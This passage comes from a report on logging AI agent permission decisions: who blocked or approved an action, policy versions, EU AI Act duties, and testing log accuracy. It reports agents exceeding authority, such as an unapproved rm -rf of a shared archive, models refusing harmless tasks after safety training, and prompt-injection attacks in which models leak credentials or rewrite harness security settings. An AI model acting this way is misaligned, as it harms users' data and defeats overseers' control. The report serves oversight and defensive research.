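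A session that stays in one mode produces no such event, which is one reason to put the starting mode in the header. Such changes can matter more than any single approval. In this example, which uses Claude Code's names for the modes, the operator changes the mode about an hour into the run:

```
20:00:00  HEADER    pol-31   permission_mode default
21:02:40  CHANGE    pol-31 to pol-32
                    from_mode default, to_mode bypassPermissions
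                    changed_by account op-17, trigger shift_tab
21:15:08  PROPOSAL  p-0533   rm -rf /srv/shared/archive
21:15:10  DECISION  p-0533   guard model, would reject
21:15:10  DECISION  p-0533   code, approved
21:15:12  EFFECT    p-0533   completed, archive gone
```

Without the change entry, the deletion looks like a security failure. According to the header, a person must approve shell commands, but nobody approved this one, and the guard model flagged it. An investigator would probably look for how the command bypassed the approval prompt.

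The change entry shows that op-17 had turned the prompt off twelve minutes earlier. The agent didn't evade anything, and the harness followed its new setting. The header lists the guard model as observing, so its objection had no effect.

The entry also shows a separate fault in the harness, which should have refused the mode change. According to the header, op-17 may approve deletions only in the cache and may not change the mode. Fixing the approval prompt would not have prevented the loss.

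The harness should write a change entry whenever the rules, the mode, the hooks, the model, the list of approvers or a check's enforcing status changes. Each entry needs the old and new values, the time, the person or code responsible, and the reason if there is one. For a temporary policy, the harness also has to log when it ends and which policy it restores.

The order of these entries also affects how a reader interprets them. Claude Code numbers its events from zero each time the program starts, so a resumed session can repeat earlier numbers. A reader who sorted by number alone might place the mode change after the deletion. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the number only to order events with the same timestamp.

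### Tying each decision to a policy version

Open Policy Agent (OPA) records the policy version with each decision. According to its *Decision Logs*, an undated page with a sample from version 1.19.0, each log entry contains a unique `decision_id`, the input, the result and the revision of each policy bundle (a package of rules) that OPA was using when it evaluated the request. If the rules have identifiers, the entry can also list those that OPA evaluated successfully.

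The revision in OPA's sample is an encoded label containing a catalogue name and the number 4071. The label helps an investigator only if the company kept that revision. Even then, a rerun may give a different result, because a rule can fetch data from another server while it runs. OPA can save the fetched data for a later replay, but it discards that data if the log entry would exceed the upload limit with it included.

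OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, logs every attempted outbound connection, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), a promotional page updated on 18 March. Each entry gives the destination, the port, the program that made the attempt, and whether OpenShell allowed or denied it. A separate command shows which policy revision was active at each point in the run, even if the policy changed while the agent was working.

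| | OPA | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the policy version | In each decision entry | A dated history of revisions |
| Allowed requests | Logged unless a setting removes them | Logged, according to NVIDIA |
| Scope | Requests that a program sends to OPA | Outbound network connections |
| The archive's deletion | An entry only if the harness asks OPA | No entry in this log, because the deletion is local |

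Matching decisions to policies by time works if the clocks agree and no decision coincides with a policy change. Recording the policy version in each entry avoids both problems, so it is the safer design for recorded decisions. But an action that no check examined has no entry to hold the version, so the disk-space agent's log needs both a `policy_id` in every decision and a dated history of headers and changes.

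OPA's settings can also produce silent approvals. A drop rule removes selected decisions from the log, and one example in the documentation removes every allowed request of a certain kind. OPA also drops entries when decisions arrive faster than a configured limit. When OPA removes a sensitive field, it lists the removal in the entry, but when it drops the whole entry, there is nowhere to list it. The policy header should include the drop rules and the rate limit, because readers need them to judge whether the absence of a denial in the log is evidence that no request was denied.

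### Who should see the policy

Operators need to know which protections are on. An operator who wrongly thinks the guard model is enforcing may approve a risky command, expecting it to catch any mistake. But few operators will read the full policy during a shift, and a detailed list of thresholds could help a dishonest operator avoid triggering them. A permanent line on the screen, such as "Deletions run without approval", gives most of the benefit.

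Auditors have the strongest case for seeing the policy's full text and every earlier version. Shi and DiFranzo include policy versions, permissions and retained decisions in the evidence that auditors need. The text also reveals which actions nobody checks, so a leaked copy would help an attacker. Restricting who can read the text and logging each access is better than redacting it, since an auditor can't judge a rule that appears as `Bash([REDACTED])`.

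A colleague whose project files were in the archive had no part in the session and may not know that an agent deleted them. Shi and DiFranzo argue that such people need to know what the agent did and under what authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get the action corrected. Only one of their 63 sources clearly described a way to challenge an action, and that source was about AI design in general rather than a running agent.

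This colleague would learn little from the full policy, which might also expose other people's data. A short notice would be more useful: "An AI agent deleted your project folder at 21:15. Human approval was off at the time. Quote p-0533 to ask for recovery." With that number, the company can find the same record its auditors use.

Telling the model that deletions need approval lets it request approval from the operator first, instead of retrying a blocked command, and explain the limits correctly. But showing it the full policy would expose gaps in the checks, as a denial message that quotes the matched pattern does. A model told that a check only records actions and doesn't block them might also behave differently than it would under enforcement. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats a related problem, models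 that can detect when they are being tested, as a research priority.

A general description of the limits is again the safer choice, although an evaluator may want to withhold even that to see what the model does without a warning. Either way, the log should include what the model was told, because a proposal to delete the archive is more serious if the model knew deletions were forbidden.

Claude Code's `claude_code.system_prompt` event contains the standing instructions sent to the model. It requires both prompt logging and a detailed form of tracing that is still in beta. Very long instructions may be cut off.

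### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under EU safety law. The original date was 2 August 2026. All three dates are in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. An agent that only frees disk space would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could.

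| Article | What it requires | Must the log name the decider? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Only the people who verify results in certain biometric systems |
| 14 | The design must let people oversee the system, intervene and override its output | No general duty |
| 19 | Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | No |
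| 26 | Deployers must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | No general duty |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the logging of events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The exception in the table is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. This is still not a full decider field, because the log doesn't have to record whether a hook or guard model stopped an action.

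Article 12 doesn't mention policy versions either. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. It advises companies to base this on their risk assessment and the system's purpose. On that approach, a company that relies on human approval to prevent harm has good reason to log when somebody turns approval off.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures involve delegation or oversight. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but the missing mode change is a good example of the failure it describes.

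Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says an organisation chart isn't enough evidence of this and recommends recording the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and how cases are escalated. The policy header can hold most of these details, and the decision record shows who actually answered.

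The six-month minimum appears in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision for providers, and in the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Claude Code deletes local session transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that had to keep them as part of its logs would need to raise that limit or store copies elsewhere. Claude Code's `retention_sweep` event shows the limit in force on each machine.

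### International standards and the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a scientific agreement with no legal force. Its companion report on agents defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, results and reasoning, including rejected plans. Under a separate principle on identity, it recommends having a way to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation.

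These principles support naming the decider, since nobody can fully reconstruct a blocked deletion without knowing what blocked it. But the report doesn't list the decider as a required field. Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident records. They cite Article 12 as the clearest example, though it requires automatic recording without mentioning protection against tampering.

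The companion report draws on several ISO and IEC standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk. ISO and IEC also have a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. A company that plans to claim conformity with it should check whether the current text includes a decider field. If it doesn't, the company can still require one, for example in its contract with the harness's supplier.

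## Testing the log and drawing conclusions from it

A log that has a field for the decider can still record the wrong decider. To check for this, a tester has to cause each outcome on purpose, so that they know the true decider, and then compare it with the one in the log.

### Causing every outcome on purpose

The file-server company could run this test on a copy of the server with worthless files in the archive folder. A short script can replace the model in most trials and return a fixed tool call, because a real model may not propose the deletion every time.

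| Outcome | How to cause it | Independent proof |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Ask a real model for something it usually declines | The raw response, read by a person |
| A provider filter stops the response | Replay a saved response with a filter's stop reason | The saved response |
| A deny rule blocks the call | Add a rule against `rm` and turn off all hooks | The same call runs without the rule |
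| A hook blocks the call | Add a hook that denies `rm`, with no deny rule | The hook's own log |
| The guard model blocks the call | Turn the guard model on and remove matching rules | The guard model's saved answer |
| A person says no | Have a tester click "No" | A screen recording |
| Nobody answers | Leave the prompt open past its time limit | A screen recording |
| The prompt crashes | Make the approval callback return an invalid result | The application's error log |
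| A hook changes the command | Have the hook narrow the path | The files left on the disk |

The tester runs every row once in an interactive session and once in an unattended one, because Claude Code labels some of these outcomes differently in the two. In an unattended session, the tester can receive the approval request through the application's own approval screen. The test also needs to include actions approved by a rule, by a person and under a standing approval, since a log can mislabel those too. The company should repeat the test after each update of the harness.

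Replaying a saved response tests only how the harness handles a filter's signal. If the provider has since changed that signal, the test will still pass but the live log will be wrong.

The guard model needs several trials because it can fail in more than one way. In Cowork, Anthropic records the guard model's decisions in an attribute called `classifier_verdict`, next to the source `config`. As of 24 November 2026, the value is `block` for a denial, `no_verdict` if the check ran without a usable answer, and `unavailable` if it couldn't run or finish. But a check that fails partway through can also be recorded as `block`, so a tester should cut the guard model's connection both before and during a check.

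A tester can also check whether the log loses entries when the whole harness crashes. Claude Code exports log events every five seconds by default, so the tester can kill the process just after a decision and see whether the last entries were saved.

### Comparing the true decider with the logged one

Suppose the company runs 20 trials for each true decider and gets this invented result:

| True decider | Logged: model | Filter | Code | Guard model | Person | Nobody | No entry |
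|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Provider filter | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard model | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody (timeout or crash) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The log is correct in 97 of 120 trials (81%), but that average is of little use to an investigator. The log records every human rejection correctly, but it also attributes half of the timeouts and crashes to a person, so a third of the entries that name a person are wrong.

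How reliable such an entry is in real use depends on how common each outcome is. If real use produced 90 human rejections for every 10 timeouts and crashes, 95 entries would name a person, and 90 of those would be correct. With the same software, these entries would be wrong much more often at a company whose reviewers often leave the prompt unanswered.

If errors occur at random, a label that was correct in all 20 trials could still be wrong up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. One trial may be enough for a deny rule that always follows the same path through the code, but timeouts and overlapping calls need many.

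### Missing decisions in headless mode

According to an unconfirmed report, Claude Code 2.1.42 wrote no `tool_decision` events in headless mode (runs started with the `-p` option and no interactive terminal). An undated edition of Anthropic's *Monitoring*, with notes on versions as late as 2.1.269, explains how the event's values differ in such runs, so later versions evidently write it. The guide doesn't confirm the gap or name a version that fixed it. Checking the project's issue tracker and testing 2.1.42 directly would help anyone who relies on logs from that version.

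Such a gap in the `tool_decision` events would hide denials in particular. After a tool runs, Claude Code writes a `tool_result` event that repeats the source of the permission decision, so an approval would still leave a trace. A rejected call produces no `tool_result`. If an unattended agent tried to delete the archive ten times and a rule blocked each attempt, these events would contain no record of the attempts.

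To test for the gap, somebody runs one permitted and one forbidden command in headless mode with telemetry on:

- If no events arrive at all, the export isn't working.
- If `api_request` and `tool_result` arrive but `tool_decision` doesn't, the version has the gap.
- If the permitted command has a decision event and the forbidden one doesn't, the log is missing only denials.

A hook that records each proposal before the rules apply would preserve the attempts in all three cases.

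### What 1,000 runs say about the model

Once the labels are reliable, an evaluator can count them. Suppose an evaluator gives the disk-space task to the agent 1,000 times, each time on a fresh copy of the server, and gets these invented results:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never reached the point of dealing with the archive | 200 |
| The model refused to delete it | 500 |
| The model proposed the deletion and code blocked it | 240 |
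| The model proposed the deletion and a person rejected it | 45 |
| The deletion ran | 15 |

The archive survived in 985 of 1,000 runs, but a report that called the agent "98.5 percent safe" would be describing the model, the rules and the reviewer together. The model reached the dangerous step in only 800 runs. It refused in 500 of them (62.5%) and proposed the deletion in the other 300 (37.5%). The rules and the reviewer stopped 285 of those proposals.

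Both figures are correct. An operator needs the first to decide whether to keep the system running as it is. A developer who wants to move the model to a harness without those checks needs the second, and could cause many deletions by relying on the first.

The 200 runs that never reached the step raise the system's score but test nothing. If a more capable model reached the step every time and everything else stayed the same, about 19 deletions would run instead of 15, and the score would fall to 98.1% even though the model's judgment was no worse.

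A labelling error would carry over into these results. If a provider filter had stopped 50 of the 500 runs labelled as refusals, the model would have refused in 450 of the 750 runs in which it had a choice, or 60%. The 98.5% would stay the same, so nobody looking only at that number would notice the mistake.

### Harmless because unable

Real agents also get credit for avoiding dangerous steps that they failed to reach or understand. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's apparent safety comes from this in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They collected 700 moments from real phone use in which the next action decides whether something goes wrong. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe". An agent that taps an unrelated part of the screen does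 neither.

The researchers gave eight agents the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and compared each agent's next action with a safe and an unsafe reference action. Their main results cover the 684 moments that a program could score. For four of the agents, in percent:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | No harm done | Safe, if it did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
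| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 20.2 |

AutoGLM caused slightly less harm than Gemini, but it chose the safe action less than a third as often, and most of its harmless results came from doing nothing relevant. The last column, like the 62.5% in the 1,000-run example, leaves out cases in which the agent never made the choice.

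Tang and colleagues tested whether "neither" reflects inability. Across the eight agents, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking either the safe or the unsafe action (r = 0.906) and only weakly with choosing the safe one (r = 0.239). When they removed the screenshots from a subset of 200 cases, the "neither" share rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average, while unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Counting only harmful actions would therefore make the agents look safer, when the drop came from their no longer being able to see the screen.

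The "neither" category is an imperfect measure of inability. In 98 of the 2,390 "neither" answers, the agent asked the user for confirmation where the reference expected a particular tap, and many people would call asking safe. Counting these answers as safe raised no agent's score by more than 4.8 points and left the ranking unchanged. The test covers single decisions in Chinese Android apps, so the percentages may not apply to an agent on a file server.

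The log therefore needs at least two values for "no proposal", one for an agent that refused and one for an agent that had no opportunity to act. Tang and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they knew which screen each agent was seeing. A harness can similarly record whether the agent had listed the archive folder and whether it had a working shell. If both answers are no, the missing proposal can't be counted as a refusal.

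### Removing a check

The code in the 1,000-run example blocked 240 deletions. It is tempting to conclude that without it 240 more would have run, for a total of 255, but the person reviews whatever the code lets through. Let n be the number of runs that reach the step, p the share in which the model proposes the deletion, c the share of proposals that code blocks, and h the share of the remainder that the person rejects. The number of deletions is

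n × p × (1 − c) × (1 − h) = 800 × 0.375 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 15.

Without the code, c is zero, and 75 deletions would run if nothing else changed. But the person would now see 300 dangerous prompts instead of 60, so h would probably change too. It might rise if the commands that the code used to block are the obvious ones, or it might fall sharply. Testers in Anthropic's approval experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, 259 deletions would run, more than the simple addition predicts.

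Removing a safety check can also change the model's behaviour. The model may be more careful if its instructions no longer mention the check, or it may no longer make other attempts that a block had prompted. An evaluator can test this by running the task again on a disposable copy with the check removed.

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who logged proposal, decision and effect separately, shows how much the setup affects the proposals. They tested four models on twelve sets of instructions for controlling devices. For each set, they wrote one request that met every condition and three that asked for exactly the same action with one condition unmet, such as a resident's consent. Each model saw every request three times, which gives 108 trials without permission per model and setup. The number of unauthorised effects was:

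| Model | Full instructions | Trimmed instructions | Trimmed, with the conditions in the prompt | Trimmed, with a check before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

The trimming procedure deleted any clause that the model didn't need for permitted tasks. It removed about 95% or more of the clauses, and every trimmed version still passed its tests on those tasks. The tests couldn't reveal that a consent rule had been deleted, because consent was present in every task. A test of a log has the same weakness if it includes only commands that the rules allow.

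In a follow-up, the researchers combined the check with a prompt about the agent's responsibilities. Again, no model caused an unauthorised effect. But in the 108 trials without permission, GPT-5.6-sol proposed the action 63 times, Qwen 86 times, Grok 96 times and Gemma 102 times. A report of "zero violations" would be true of all four systems, but it would hide that each model proposed the action in most of these trials.

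GPT-5.6-sol's 63 blocked proposals also don't amount to 63 prevented harms. The same model caused no harms when its prompt stated the conditions and there was no check. The two prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, but it shows that the number of blocks isn't a fixed property of the model.

The separate stages also helped explain why permitted tasks failed. In the main experiment, every such failure with the check in place happened at the proposal stage. In a stricter version of the follow-up, 18 of 144 permitted requests failed. Ten were refusals. In the other eight, the model made a reasonable request, but the check denied it because it included an optional setting, `range_days: 7`, that the stored permission didn't list. Fixing the refusals requires different instructions, while fixing the denials requires a less rigid check.

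Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a real camera. With trimmed instructions and no check, both GPT-5.6-sol and Gemma reached the camera even when the request lacked permission. With the check in place, neither did, because GPT-5.6-sol declined to propose the stream and the check stopped Gemma. A log kept at the camera would then have been the same for both models.

The study used few scenarios, and nobody tried to trick the agents. Its zeros apply only to actions the researchers defined as violations.

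### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Two benchmarks from 2026 try to trick the agent by giving it an ordinary task and hiding a hostile instruction in the material it reads, such as a document or a configuration file. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent causes the effect the attacker wanted.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTBENCH*, built 300 pairs of tasks, with one harmless and one hostile version in each pair. They first ran 15 models in the same harness, an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Attack success ranged from 10.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They then ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in six harnesses, and the rate ranged from 73.7% to 94.4%. They concluded that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness.

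In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran 128 cases three times on each of 14 combinations of model and harness. They emphasise that attacks on one model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 54.7% of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% of the time in the Nanobot harness. They regard safety as a property of the model and harness together.

Much of the disagreement comes from the way each study describes its numbers. For the models that appear in both, attack success in percent was:

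| Model | ActBench, OpenClaw | HarnessRisk, OpenClaw | HarnessRisk, Nanobot | HarnessRisk, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4 | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.8 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.4 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 25.0 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.8 | 75.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

In HarnessRisk, changing the model while keeping the harness fixed moves the rate by 43 to 51 points, compared with 16 to 42 points for changing the harness while keeping the model fixed. So the model matters somewhat more in this study as well, and GLM-5.2 is the extreme case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only model that Yao and colleagues tested on several harnesses, and its spread across harnesses is similar in the two studies, at 21 points in ActBench and 28 in HarnessRisk.

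DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also a poor choice for measuring the effect of a harness in general. It was the most vulnerable of the 15 models, so a worse harness than OpenClaw could hardly have raised its rate further. A model in the middle of the range might have varied much more. Testing 15 models but only six harnesses also tends to make the spread between models look wider.

A larger problem is that the table doesn't support a single ranking of models or harnesses. GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw was far safer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in ActBench but less safe in HarnessRisk. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was safer on Hermes than on OpenClaw in ActBench, with a rate of 79.2%, but less safe on Hermes in HarnessRisk. The studies used different attacks and releases of OpenClaw, and these differences evidently matter about as much as the model or the harness.

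Neither study's attack success rate shows what stopped an attack that failed. The harness may have blocked it, or it may have presented the hostile text in a way that led the model to refuse. Bai and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which GLM-5.2 released credentials on OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request on Nanobot. They suggest that the harnesses give the model different information about where a text came from and what the user has authorised. If so, the harness caused the difference, but the model still made the decision. Yao and colleagues point out that changing the harness in ActBench also changed the model's context, its memory and the permission checks all at once.

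HarnessRisk also shows why a warning in the agent's text doesn't count as a refusal. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%. So both happened in at least 46.9% of runs. An evaluator who searched transcripts for warnings would have counted those runs as safe.

HarnessRisk used GPT-5.4 to judge outcomes. The model agreed with fixed rules on attack success in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs, which is enough to support the large differences but not small ones.

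### Enforcing safety outside the model

If models propose harmful actions this often, one response is to stop relying on them to refuse. The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that training a model to refuse is the wrong tool for agents. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognise it. When an agent deletes a folder with `rm -rf /srv/shared/archive`, the harm depends on whether the user had authorised the deletion, and the command is the same either way.

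Li and Zhao define a good action as one that accomplishes what the user wanted, uses no more authority than the user granted, and isn't controlled by an outsider's instruction. A score that records only whether the model refused or complied can't detect when an agent exceeds the user's authority. For example, an agent that is asked to free disk space and deletes an archive without permission would pass, because it complied with a harmless request.

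They support the argument with earlier experiments. In one, a model trained to resist hostile instructions deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks that avoided the usual warning signs, while the untrained version refused. Trained models also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained one. Without this training, leading models used only the least authority necessary in fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that a tool with narrow permissions often requires more details, such as a folder name, than one with access to everything.

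Li and Zhao therefore want a check outside the model, at the point where the harness runs an action. The check compares the action with a written grant of authority, then permits it, narrows it or passes it to a person. Zhan and colleagues' results support this, since of the first four setups, only the one with their check had no unauthorised effects caused by any model.

The same results count against the stronger claim that models can't learn to respect authority. Li and Zhao assume that the model has no information about what the user has granted. When Zhan and colleagues put the conditions into the prompt, two of the four models caused no violations, so a model can evidently use this information. But Gemma was given the same conditions and caused 28 violations, which means a company can't assume that a model will comply.

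A check outside the model has its own limits. Someone has to write down what the agent is authorized to do, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem for open-ended tasks. For example, the task "free disk space" doesn't settle whether the agent may delete a six-year-old archive. The authorization also has to cover any agents that the first one starts, and a check that is too strict will block useful work.

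An attacker can also target the rules. In HarnessRisk, attacks on the harness's configuration had the highest average success rate on all three harnesses. Many worked by changing a security setting during a task the user had authorised. If the agent had added `/srv/shared` to the folders it may delete, the check would have approved the archive's deletion. The log would correctly show that a rule allowed it, but the important record would be the one showing who changed that rule.

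If the check needs judgment, another model may have to do it, and that model will also make mistakes. Yao and colleagues tested five detectors on 300 hostile and 300 harmless cases. The most sensitive one, a scanner that inspects files before the agent runs, caught 270 of the hostile cases but wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones. AgentDoG, a guard model, wrongly flagged only 8 harmless cases but missed 133 hostile ones. Yao and colleagues didn't test what would happen if the detectors could block actions.

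A company can enforce its rules outside the model and still choose a model that seldom breaks them. In the 1,000-run example, a model that proposed the deletion half as often would halve the number of deletions if the checks caught the same share of proposals.

### Reviewing an incident

When something has gone wrong, the same records have to explain a single case. An investigator should first copy every log and transcript, because some software deletes them automatically. A sensible order for reading them starts with the evidence that the agent had the least chance to influence:

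1. **The state of the disk, the backups and the operating system's own records.** These establish what happened to the archive and when.
2. **The decision and effect entries.** These name the decider, provided that the log has passed the test above and nobody has altered it since.
3. **The policy header and later changes.** These show which checks could have acted.
4. **The provider's original responses.** These show whether a filter intervened and which model answered.
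5. **The transcript.** This shows what the model had read and what it proposed.
6. **Explanations from the agent and the people involved.** These suggest what else to look for, and the investigator checks them against the rest.

An investigator who starts with the agent's explanation may read the other records as confirming it. If the agent wrote that a person had approved a deletion, a `user_permanent` entry looks like proof, although it may record only a standing approval for something else.

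In Claude Code, several identifiers connect these records. `prompt.id` links everything that followed from one instruction, `tool_use_id` links a decision to the proposal in the transcript, and `request_id` provides a link to the provider's response. Anthropic warns that the transcript's format is internal and changes between versions, so a program that joins the records may break after an update. The investigator should therefore note the Claude Code version before working with the records.

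Claude Code also writes a `compaction` event when it replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. If compaction happened between the operator's warning about the archive and the deletion, the model may no longer have had the warning in its context. Someone reading only the transcript could think the model had ignored it.

After an incident, people often want to know whether the agent has done the same thing before. There may be thousands of old transcripts, too many to read by hand, but a program can search them. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, an undated guide, describes an open-source tool that the institute built with Meridian Labs to do this. The tool runs scanners, which are functions that each look for one signal in a transcript. One existing scanner looks for refusals and is meant to exclude cases where the model was unable to act. Another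 finds calls to tools the agent didn't have, which are good evidence of inability.

The guide's pipeline has seven stages. For the archive, they could be:

1. The investigator states the purpose, which is to find out whether the deletion was an isolated case.
2. The company collects the agent's transcripts in one database and removes personal data.
3. Somebody reads a few of them, including some from runs that went well.
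4. The investigator turns the question into a signal that a program can find, such as a proposed `rm` command with a path in `/srv/shared`.
5. A developer writes a scanner for that signal.
6. People check a sample of the scanner's results against the correct answers.
7. The investigator uses the results, either to fix a problem at once or to calculate how often the agent makes such proposals.

The trials from the log test can be used to check a refusal scanner at the sixth stage, because the company already knows who or what decided the action in each trial. A scanner that labels a provider filter's message as a refusal in those trials will do the same in the old transcripts. Even an accurate scanner reads only the transcript, so the investigator still has to join its results to the decision entries.

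Sometimes too few records survive to test the log or draw conclusions from it. For example, Brian Kuan reports that Hugging Face recovered only part of the logs after the July 2026 intrusion into its systems. He says investigators could establish the intrusion's rough scale and duration but could not fully reconstruct what the agent did. Kuan develops logging software and has an interest in promoting logging, so the investigators' own reports are the better source for details.

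Where part of a log is missing, nobody can tell whether the model declined an action or a control blocked it. An incident report should therefore list the systems and hours for which no log survives, and record the decider for those gaps as "unknown".
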